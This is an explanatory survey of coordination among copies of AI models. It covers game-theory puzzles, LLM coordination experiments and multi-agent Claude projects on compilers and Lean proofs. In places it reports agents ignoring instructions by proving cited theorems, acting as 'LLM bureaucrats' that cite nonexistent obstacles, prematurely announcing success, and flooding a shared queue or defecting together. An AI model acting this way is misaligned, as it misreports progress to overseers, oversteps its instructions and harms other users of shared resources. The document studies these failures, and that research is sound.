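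The puzzle arises if the copy thinks it is choosing for both intersections. With its belief fixed at 3/5, continuing with probability 1/3 seems best and appears to be worth 1.8. But if both copies switch to that rule, the true average falls from 4/3 to 1. The mistake is to keep the old belief while changing the behaviour that produced it. If the copies repeatedly update the belief and choose again, they end up continuing with probability 4/9. That rule is consistent with the belief it produces, but it is worth only 1.19.

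If the copies cannot randomise, the best plan is for both to continue, which is worth 1. A copy at an intersection thinks it is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 2, assuming its partner continues. But a partner that reasons identically also exits, and the pair earns 0.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. A driver at one intersection controls only the action there, and should expect to reason the same way at the other. On this view, continuing with probability 2/3 is right both before the trip and at an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that when only one action can be changed at a time, departing from the best plan never helps.

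Bad plans can also pass this test. For example, B,B passes if a single forgetful copy saves both halves of the file-format job, one after the other. Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver can coordinate only before setting out.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that this assumption is reasonable but not the only one possible. They ask why a driver who changes his action now should not treat the change as evidence about what he will do later, in identical circumstances. The objection is stronger for copies of a model, because they run the same weights. Even so, they call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". A developer writing the prompt can follow that rule and use 2/3.

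Others question the belief of 3/5. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a person once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake the person twice and erase the memory of the first waking before the second. "Thirders" think the person, when woken, should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that the driver's paradox depends on the thirder answer and disappears for halfers.

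A halfer-style rule gives each trip its original probability and divides it equally among that trip's intersections. If the driver recalculates these beliefs for every candidate policy, each policy is worth the same on the road as it was in advance, so continuing with probability 2/3 remains the best. But a driver who uses the rule to choose one act at a time would abandon that policy. Under it, the probability of being at the first intersection is 2/3, so continuing seems to be worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3.

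Halfer-style beliefs can also lead to losing bets. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a driver who meets one intersection or two, depending on a fair coin, and is offered the same bet at each. The bet wins $1.10 if there is one intersection and loses $1 if there are two. A driver who puts the chance of one intersection at 1/2 always accepts, and so wins $1.10 half the time and loses $1 twice the other half.

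### How hard it is to find the best policy with imperfect memory

The link between forgetful players and teams also appears in bridge, where partners cannot see each other's cards. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes how researchers used results about forgetful players to analyse the bidding. It credits Koller and Megiddo with proving that equilibria are NP-hard to compute in games with imperfect recall.

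Tewolde and colleagues study a single forgetful player in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). One of their constructions replaces two players with one who acts twice and forgets the first action before taking the second. The map-colouring problem from the tiger section can take the same form. One person sees a country, names a colour, forgets both, then sees another country and names a colour. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard even for one player. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the framework to several players.

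Passing the test of one action at a time is a weaker requirement. In the driver's problem, it only requires the slope of 4p − 3p² to be zero, which is also where gradient training stops.

### A light with no agreed meaning

The driver's problem has a single best shared policy, but copies that need a code for exchanging information have more than one best code, because swapping the meanings of two signals gives an equally good one.

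Agents that train together can settle on such a code, but it may not work with agents from other training runs. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found that agents trained with one method for the card game Hanabi averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners (*self-play*) and 2.52 with agents from other training runs (*cross-play*). Their remedy, *other-play*, randomly relabels interchangeable features such as card colours for each agent during training, so that arbitrary codes stop working. It raised the cross-play average to 15.32.

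In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and a wall separates her from Bob. She can end the game, remove the wall, or use a light that Bob can see. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess.

| Alice's choice | Team's payoff |
|---|---|
| End the game | 1 |
| Remove the wall | 5, if Bob names the animal he now sees |
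| Leave the light off or turn it on | 10 if Bob guesses correctly, −10 if wrongly, 0.5 if he declines |

Removing the wall leaves the team with 5 instead of 10 for a correct guess. Using the light subtracts nothing, but the rules don't define its meaning. If Bob reads it correctly with probability r, signalling yields 10r − 10(1 − r) = 20r − 10 on average, which exceeds 5 only if r is above 75%.

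Copies need a very stable preference to agree more than 75% of the time. Suppose each copy independently takes "on" to mean "cat" with probability c, and "dog" otherwise. Two copies then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which is above 75% only if each copy picks the same meaning more than about 85% of the time.

A single shared policy could earn the full 10, because each copy can use its name, Alice or Bob, to determine which part of the code to follow. So if two copies of a model score less than 10, it is because they failed to settle on one of the two good codes.

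### What happened when models learned that their partner was a copy

Hayler and colleagues estimated each model's behaviour by prompting it 100 times from the same position. They then added an instruction saying that an identical instance was playing the other role. A model that consistently treated the same code as the natural one could now use it safely.

Coordination got worse with the new instruction. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on whichever animal it saw. When the animal was a dog, two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, went from removing the wall more than 95% of the time to about 50%. As Bob, they also guessed more often instead of declining.

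A light that is on for both animals gives Bob no information, so a guess is worth 0 on average. If Bob always guesses, Alice earns 3.75 on average when she removes the wall 75% of the time and otherwise sends this signal. If she removes the wall only 5% of the time, she earns 0.25 on average.

One plausible explanation is that the model chose an act when it needed to choose a policy. An instance that sees a dog can decide that a lit bulb naturally means "dog", and another that sees a cat can decide that it naturally means "cat". Each choice sounds sensible for the animal in view. The flaw appears only when one asks what the same model would have done with the other animal. (Hayler and colleagues do not isolate the cause. They suspect both weak reasoning about the partner and a failure to notice that no code exists.)

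Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself in the original game. As Alice, it consistently used "on" for a cat, and as Bob, it read the light the same way. In one episode, it acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then picked one anyway. Its choice worked with a copy but failed with GPT-5.2, which took the lit bulb as a warning about a dog.

### Writing out the whole policy

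Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a program covering both roles before play began. The prompt said that the program would face independently written ones, possibly from other models. They then paired programs that the same model had written in separate runs:

| Model | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | The same, with written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
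| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | 5.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 4.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 5.00 |

The third and fourth columns are based on only three pairs of programs per model, so the exact averages mean little. Even so, GPT-5.2 did very differently in the two settings. Its separate programs nearly always agreed on a code, but when it played by choosing one move at a time, it sent the same signal for both animals, even after learning that its partner was a copy.

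A complete policy still needs a stable way to break the tie. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that worked well on their own, but pairs of them scored far below 0, the expected score for random guessing, which means the two programs in a pair mostly used opposite codes.

Many programs chose a code by ordering the animals and the light's states and matching the first with the first. Even copies that agree on this method can disagree on the order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German, so two copies working in different languages could reach opposite codes by the same rule. When Hayler and colleagues translated the game or replaced "on" and "off" with red and blue lights, several models changed how often they removed the wall, although the payoffs were the same.

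A developer who runs both copies can avoid all of this by adding "the light is on for a cat and off for a dog" to their shared prompt.

### More reasoning and newer models

More reasoning did not reliably help in the original game, where models were not told whether their partner was a copy. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. With more reasoning, it more often made up a code and assumed that its partner would use it too. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend.

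Newer models removed the wall more often as their reasoning effort rose, but to very different degrees:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The small Qwen3-14B did better than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has roughly a trillion parameters.

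Removing the wall is the right choice with a stranger, but not always the best one with a copy. In a later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 games as Alice, five of them with itself, and scored exactly 5 in every game, so it must have removed the wall each time. It was safer than Gemini 3 Pro with other models, but gave up the 10 points that Gemini 3 Pro could earn with a copy.

### Shared written principles

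Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers give their agents a common set of coordination principles. Their handwritten principles rule out any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. An agent checks whether a different code would work equally well, or whether two interchangeable players could swap roles. Under this test, the agent can't use "on" to mean "cat", but it can remove the wall.

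With these principles in their prompts, four models scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat and Dog, whether they played with themselves or with one another. Without them, the 16 pairings averaged 3.3. Examples of good coordination from other games raised the average to 4.3, but some pairs still failed. Each pairing played only five games, so the gain from examples could be chance.

The principles help some copies and hurt others. In the table of programs, they raised the scores of the failing pairs written by Claude and DeepSeek, but halved those of the pairs written by Gemini and GPT-5.2, which already agreed on a code.

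The principles also stopped copies from learning a code together. In a ten-round version of the game, always revealing the answer earns 50 and a working code can earn up to 100. Two copies can agree on a code during the first rounds, since both can see how earlier signals turned out. Without the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, both averaged exactly 50.

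Hayler and colleagues used an automated search to produce a shorter set of principles. Under these principles, agents should prefer actions that would be reasonable if the partner interpreted them in any of several plausible ways, and avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. The principles were developed with programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast, but they also improved that model's results when it chose moves one at a time, by more than the handwritten version did.

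Neither version gives the copies role labels when the game lacks them. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge. If both stay on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses, with a penalty of 1,000 points. The handwritten principles discourage agents from arbitrarily deciding who goes first. They raised the average score of Grok 4.1 Fast pairs from −150 to −16, largely by preventing collapses. But the share of games that ended in failure rose from 14% to 30%, because the two copies often stood at the edge, each waiting for the other to go.

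## Teams of Claude agents on software and proof projects

The games with philosophers, lights and bridges have rules short enough that one can work out what the copies could have scored. A software project has no payoff table, its agents choose among thousands of possible tasks, and their work can clash in ways nobody listed in advance. One can still ask, for each failure, whether a single agent could have improved the result by acting differently while the others acted the same.

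Most of the detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which is reporting on its own Claude models. They are mainly case studies, with few controlled comparisons. The most similar outside work comes from Meta, whose researchers also used Claude.

### Sixteen copies write a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

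Each copy worked in its own isolated environment and sent finished changes to a shared repository managed with git, which tracks and merges changes to files. Whenever a session ended, a loop started a new one with the same prompt. The team had no lead agent, and the copies could communicate only through the repository.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code, builds Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

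The copies used locks to avoid doing the same work twice. Before starting a task, a copy claimed it by writing a text file named after the task, such as "parse_if_statement", in a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, git accepted whichever file arrived first and made the other copy choose again. Both copies could follow the same rule because the order of arrival determined which one kept the task. When a copy finished, it merged in the others' changes, sent its own and deleted the lock.

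This works only if the copies give the same task the same name. Two human programmers might call a task "parse_if" and "if_statement_parser" and never notice that they had both taken it. Copies of one model may be less prone to this mistake because they often pick identical names.

Locks can also slow a team down. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of work at the code editor company Cursor, reports that 20 agents using locks achieved only as much as two or three would, because they waited for locks, forgot to release them or failed while holding them. An agent that forgot to release a lock could have improved the team's result on its own by releasing it, so this was not an equilibrium. Carlini's copies had less reason to wait, since a copy that lost a claim moved on to another task.

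### Giving each copy a different bug

Parallel work went well while there were many separate failing tests, because each copy could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, and worked on getting it to compile.

The kernel was one giant task, so every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Having 16 copies did not help. Sixteen copies that can see 16 jobs cover about ten of them even by choosing at random, but these copies could see only one. A lock could reserve that bug for one copy, but the other 15 would still see no other bug to fix. Numbering the copies would not have been enough either, because a rule such as "copy 7 fixes the seventh bug" is useless if only the first bug is visible.

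Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel. A new test program worked as follows:

1. It chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC.
2. It compiled the remaining files with Claude's compiler and checked whether the combined kernel worked.
3. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
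4. If the kernel failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause.

Different copies now encountered different failures and could fix them in parallel. Suppose ten files expose bugs, and each copy's tests lead it to one of the ten at random. Sixteen copies then find about eight of them on average, compared with one before.

Some files worked separately but failed together, so the copies also had to search for faulty pairs. Random selection can easily miss these pairs. If each file has a 5% chance of going to Claude's compiler, both files in a given pair go there in only one test out of 400 on average.

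The remedy changed what each copy observed, but the copies could keep the same policy. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three costs. Before the new test, pooling the copies' observations would not have helped, because they all saw the same failure. The test gave the team information that none of its members had, which raised the best result the team could reach.

Carlini used the same idea on a smaller scale for ordinary testing. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each copy always ran the same sample, so it could notice when its own change broke something. Different copies ran different samples, and sixteen independent 10% samples would together include about 81% of the tests, compared with 10% if every copy ran the same one.

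The copies stuck on the kernel bug were disorganised, not at a person-by-person optimum. If one had left the bug to the other 15 and worked on the speed of the compiled code, the team would have lost nothing on the bug and gained something elsewhere. Carlini gave some copies such jobs, including merging duplicate code, improving speed and writing documentation. A copy could probably also have written the GCC test itself, and that test was an unusually good remedy for the problem.

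*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared 180 arrangements of agents with equal budgets and found a similar divide between types of task. Extra agents helped only on some tasks that split into parts, and they sometimes severely reduced performance on sequential tasks that use many tools. The paper's formula for predicting performance accounts for only about half the variation.

### Eighteen identical branch names

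Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of copies making the same choice from a very large range of options. In one, 30 agents started at the same time to build a game together. Eighteen of them created a git branch (a separate line of changes) named "mvp-game-loop", so at least 35% of all pairs of agents chose the same name.

In another experiment, a swarm of agents had to work together and each create something impressive. Over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

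Copies that share a policy and have no labels to tell them apart will often act the same way. Anthropic expects agents outside such experiments to vary more, because they will have different histories and may run on different models.

The shared branch name was not an equilibrium, because any agent could have avoided the clash by adding its own ID number to the name. The ray tracers are harder to judge, because the task of creating something impressive doesn't specify whether variety matters. If only the quality of each project matters, duplicates may do no harm and could even help, since one agent's solution to a bug would be useful to the others. If variety matters, any of the duplicating agents could have improved the swarm's result by building something else.

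The same tendency can lead agents to flood a shared job queue or to all make the same bad decision. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting against the others but all do worse if everyone defects, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Each agent had its own reward in that game, so they were not a team.

### Merging work or staying apart

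To study projects whose parts depend on one another, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine. Each swarm shared a forum and a code repository and ran for 12 hours.

Anthropic compared five Claude models by the share of *pull requests* (proposals to add changes to the main version) that the swarm merged, and by code sharing, which measures how much an agent works on files that others have written. To calculate code sharing, Anthropic took the proportion of each file written by other agents and averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written itself. For example, an agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another scores 0.32.

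| Models | Merged most pull requests in large swarms? | Worked on the same files? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Hardly |
| Sonnet 5 | Yes | More than the other successful models |

In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Both models merged a much smaller share of their pull requests in large swarms than in small ones.

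Larger swarms would have this problem even if each agent behaved as before. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of conflicting with the work of any one other agent. The chance that it avoids every conflict is 83% with 10 agents but only 20% with 80.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, although sharing was low for all five models.

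Abandoning the pull requests was not a person-by-person optimum, because an agent could have resolved the conflicts in one useful change and merged it even if the others did not change their behaviour. Keeping to separate files is more likely to be one. If everyone else treats their files as private, an agent that starts editing them may cause conflicts and achieve little. The swarm might still do better if all its agents merged small changes often and worked on shared files.

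Anthropic's results do not show that this would have produced a better game. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people to follow. A single agent could probably have improved its swarm's game by slowing it down, so even the swarms that kept to separate files were not person-by-person optimal.

Clearer instructions made little difference to the results. One prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together, another specified the types of team, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

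### Forty-five agents look for vulnerabilities

Agents looking for security flaws depend less on one another, because a flaw that one misses doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical prompts, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code independently.

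| Mythos Preview | Coordinating swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Found per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The totals are not directly comparable because the swarm used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had instructions to stay in each project's core directories. About half of the swarm's finds were outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code alone, although the swarm's rate there was still about 50% higher. A cleaner test would give both groups the same code and the same number of tokens, and vary only whether the agents could communicate.

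The two methods together found 275 vulnerabilities, but only 12 appeared in both lists. The swarm missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found.

The swarm's members began with identical prompts, but they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Each agent's past work could therefore act as a label distinguishing it from the others, much as past moves can for two copies dividing coloured balls.

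It is unclear whether any agent could have improved the result alone. The nine missed vulnerabilities do not settle this, because a person-by-person optimum depends on what the agents know, and no agent knew where those flaws were. The swarm kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so it had not run out of useful work.

Extra searching brings diminishing returns because a flaw counts only once, however many agents find it. If each agent's only choice is where to search, the guarantee of half the optimum should therefore apply here too.

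### Three versions of one definition

Mathematical proofs can depend on one another even more closely than pieces of software do. Several of the largest agent projects have used Lean, a programming language designed for *formalisation*, which means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check every step. An agent can find out at once whether its own proof is correct, but it still has to use the same definitions as its teammates.

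*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a project that used about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 to formalise a graduate textbook on combinatorics. The runs took a week and cost about $100,000. Some agents wrote the formal statements, others proved them, and reviewers checked each change. The system formalised all 340 target definitions and theorems.

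Agents working on different chapters wrote three separate definitions of the same data type, a list of N whole numbers that never increase from one to the next. The definitions were mathematically equivalent, but a proof written for one could not directly use results about another. When the agents noticed this, they wrote a shared definition and switched two of the chapters to it. They kept the third chapter's definition because it had about 8,000 lines of supporting code around it, and proved that it was equivalent to the shared one.

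This resembles the file-format game, except that the team does not need everyone to switch together. If only one chapter switches to a new definition, it may lose its links to work that uses the old one, but a single agent can write a proof that connects the two versions.

A harder case involved an operation called the Bender–Knuth involution, which the textbook takes five pages to define. Agents wrote two definitions that did not match, and both contained errors. Other agents then proved whatever results held for the faulty definitions. When a result was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not correct the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the problem was made worse by prompts that focused on making progress with proofs and by reviewers who insisted that changes must not break existing code.

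Among these projects, this comes closest to a person-by-person optimum. An agent that corrects only the definition breaks the proofs that rely on it, so a strict reviewer rejects the change. If only the reviewer becomes more lenient, there is still no correction to approve. But one agent could in principle have succeeded alone by correcting the definition and all the affected proofs together, since some agents edited as many as 14 files at once.

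In a more ordinary kind of failure, agents went against instructions and tried to prove theorems that the textbook only cited. One attempt led them to start developing an additional theory. When one agent wrote down a cited theorem without marking it as cited, others treated the missing proof as a task. A single agent could have stopped this by adding the mark.

When the prompts required agents to document obstacles carefully, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", who explained why a distant problem prevented them from working. Looser rules led to more initiative, but also to more duplicate code and mismatched conventions.

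The system for merging changes caused a different kind of stall. It handled one change at a time, and by the time a change reached the front of the queue, the main version had often changed. The agent then had to update its change and wait again. Some agents gave up and filed a report, which launched another agent and added to the congestion. The queue would hardly have moved faster if one of the hundreds of agents had left it, so almost any individual behaviour was close to person-by-person optimal.

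Runs that ended because of restarts or technical failures used about 53% of all tokens, while runs whose work reached the main version used about 20%. Progress improved late in the project, after the researchers paused it and had separate agents clear out old reports and work out which tasks depended on which.

### A shared map of the proof

The platform Prove2Me, developed largely at Columbia University, is meant to prevent such problems by limiting what each agent needs to know about the others' work. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) explains that many agents editing the same files interfere with one another, and that a change in one file can force Lean to recheck many others.

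Prove2Me therefore stores each statement separately from its proof. Once an agent publishes a statement, nobody can change it. An agent may prove a theorem using smaller statements that are not yet proved, and each of those becomes a new task. When agents have proved all of them, the platform automatically counts the theorem as proved.

For example, one proof on the platform relies on four smaller results, and four agents can each prove one without opening the others' files. Fixed statements also make the team more like a static team, because no agent can alter a statement while another is proving it.

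The agents still have to agree on the statements. Without a shared target, several agents may formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways. Prove2Me lets the person in charge of a project set *milestones*, each with one official version of a statement. A milestone works like the instruction "always use format A".

The platform also lets agents disprove one another's statements. In one project, an agent showed that a statement in a teammate's plan was false. The teammate added a missing condition, and the corrected statement completed that part of the proof.

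Contributors to Prove2Me used six agents and two consumer subscriptions to write 151,000 lines formalising a textbook in 13 days. Meta's 30,000 runs produced slightly less code. The comparison does not isolate the platform's effect, because the books were different and the Prove2Me agents ran on newer models. It is also not fully independent of Anthropic, where Tianyi Peng, one of the platform's designers, now works.

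### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Prove2Me to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents finished in 11 days, and Anthropic published the result in September.

In several earlier attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding automatically generated ones.

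Cursor describes a similar problem in an attempt to build a web browser with Claude Opus 4.5. A single agent lost track of its work and kept announcing success too early. Splitting the plan among parallel agents got more work done, but the results were not much better.

The failed Fermat attempts were probably not person-by-person optimal, since an agent could have helped by proving one more useful lemma, whatever the other agents did. Restoring cooperation alone was harder, because an up-to-date list of unfinished work helps only if the others read it, and they have little reason to read a list that nobody maintains. Prove2Me kept a graph of the statements and had agents choose their next task from it, so the record of unfinished work was both maintained and read.

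Agents in the successful run also checked one another's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's planned proof, and the second agent abandoned that route. Humans occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

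In November, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or human direction:

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | About as capable as Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
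| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Graph of statements | Lead agent and shared database |
| Human direction | Occasional priorities | None during the run |

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was prompted to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were prompted to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Such a database can check that a task is free and assign it in a single step, so two agents that try to claim it at once cannot both succeed. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own git branch, then asked to merge them into the main version, where a grader checked them.

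In smaller trials where about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. One agent could have eased the shortage slightly by using less memory, but it could not have prevented it. For the 1,000-agent run, Martin and colleagues gave every agent its own small virtual machine.

The later run also had a head start. Its agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Like Prove2Me's milestones, these gave every agent the same official versions of the main intermediate results. The shorter time therefore reflects some mixture of this material, a newer model, more agents and a different way of coordinating them.

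Even 60 milestones are too few for 1,000 agents to each have their own. If the helpers had spread out evenly, 16 or 17 would have worked on each statement, so the lead had to divide the statements further.

OpenAI has used an even larger team. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, or about 13 million each. The project shows that very large teams can finish hard projects, but these totals do not measure how much work the agents duplicated.

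A team can also succeed without being person-by-person optimal. In the November run, a helper might have saved a little time by finding a shorter proof for its own task, though probably too little to notice in a team of 1,000.

If helpers follow its assignments, the lead, unlike any single helper, can redirect the whole team by changing only its own behaviour. A poor division of work that no helper could fix alone is then no longer a person-by-person optimum, because the lead can fix it. But the lead has to notice the problem, and simply appointing a chief executive made little difference in the game-building swarms.

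## Copies that serve different users and share a resource

The 1,000 agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem all worked towards one result. Copies that serve different users are not a team, because what helps one user can hurt another when both draw on the same calendar, budget or server. The best joint result need not be an equilibrium, so copies that agree on it may each have a reason to break the agreement.

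### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about two roads between the same places. In the modern version, the wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, they would still spend an hour, but the other half would spend only 30 minutes, so the average would be 45 minutes. This is the best possible split, because the average time is (1 − x) + x² hours, which is lowest at x = 1/2.

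The even split leaves nobody worse off, and if drivers took turns on the wide road, each would average 3/4 of an hour. But a driver whose turn it is to take the wide road can save half an hour by taking the narrow one instead. A toll on the narrow road that drivers value at half an hour can fix this by making the two roads equally attractive at the even split.

Suppose ten copies each choose a road for one user. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes k/10 of an hour when k copies choose it. With five on each road, the total travel time is 7.5 hours. A copy on the wide road that cares only about its own user switches, because that user's trip falls from 60 minutes to 36. Copies keep switching until at least nine are on the narrow road, and the total is then at least 9.1 hours. If the copies were a team that cared about the total, the first copy would not have switched,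 because switching saves its own user 24 minutes but delays the five users already on the narrow road by 6 minutes each, or 30 minutes in all.

The *price of anarchy* is a ratio that measures how much worse the worst equilibrium is than the optimum. For average travel time on Pigou's roads with many drivers, it is 4/3. A team can have a high price of anarchy too, since copies that divide jobs with diminishing returns can settle on an equilibrium worth half the optimum. But a team's optimum is also an equilibrium, so once the members reach it, none of them can gain by changing its own action alone. On Pigou's roads, the average trip takes an hour in every equilibrium, so the drivers have no better equilibrium to agree on.

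Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any road network with many small drivers and *linear* delays, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus a multiple of its traffic. Suppose a road with traffic f takes af + b, and let f\* be its traffic under the best arrangement. The argument has three steps:

1. At equilibrium every driver already has a fastest route. If the delays stayed at their equilibrium values, moving drivers to the best arrangement could not lower the total. So the equilibrium total, Σf(af + b), is at most Σf\*(af + b).
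2. The second sum exceeds the true total of the best arrangement by Σaf\*(f − f\*).
3. Since f\*(f − f\*) is never more than f²/4, this excess is at most a quarter of the equilibrium total.

Three quarters of the equilibrium total is therefore no more than the best total.

Steeper delays remove this protection. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and spends an hour, but the best split averages 0.28 hours. The ratio is 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

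### A flooded queue and simultaneous defection

In many computer systems, delays stay short until demand approaches capacity, then rise steeply. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they soon set up programs that requested a place in the queue up to 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each.

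Suppose such a queue accepts jobs at a fixed rate and picks among the incoming requests at random. A copy that doubles its requests nearly doubles its share, as long as the others do not respond. If every copy doubles its requests, the shares stay the same and the system has twice as many requests to reject. A copy that then slows down alone loses most of its share, so flooding is an equilibrium. (Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the figures show how many requests the agents wasted but not how many jobs they lost.)

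Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but says its success depends on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how readily the model collaborates. A promise to ask once a minute has the same weakness as taking turns on the wide road. A limit enforced by the queue avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on agents keeping a promise.

The same incentive appears in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Repetition can support cooperation because players can punish a defection in later rounds. In Anthropic's repeated version, the agents could talk to one another, yet they all defected at once, which sharply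 lowered their total reward.

Similarity could have helped these agents, as it can in the file-format game, but the choice they all made was to defect. If a copy assigns probability r to its partner making the same choice, its expected payoff is 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from defecting. Cooperating is better whenever r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

### Five copies and one pool

An agent that takes too much from a shared resource can destroy its own future harvest, so defection is not the better choice at every step. This is the case in GovSim, a simulation that Yuan and colleagues ran with copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Five copies share a pool of up to 100 units for at most 12 rounds. In each round, every copy privately names an amount to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100 units. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. Each copy is instructed to maximise its own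 long-run harvest, and the copies cannot exchange messages.

A full pool recovers completely if each copy takes 10 units. The copies could do this for 11 rounds and then empty the pool, for a total of 650 units. If they empty it in the first round, they get only 100.

| How each copy reasons | Average share of the 12 rounds survived | Units harvested |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 26.5% | 155 |
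| Predicting the others | 32.2% | 207 |
| Rejecting arbitrary conventions | 59.2% | 342 |
| Reading the pool as contested and dividing it | 85.2% | 400 |

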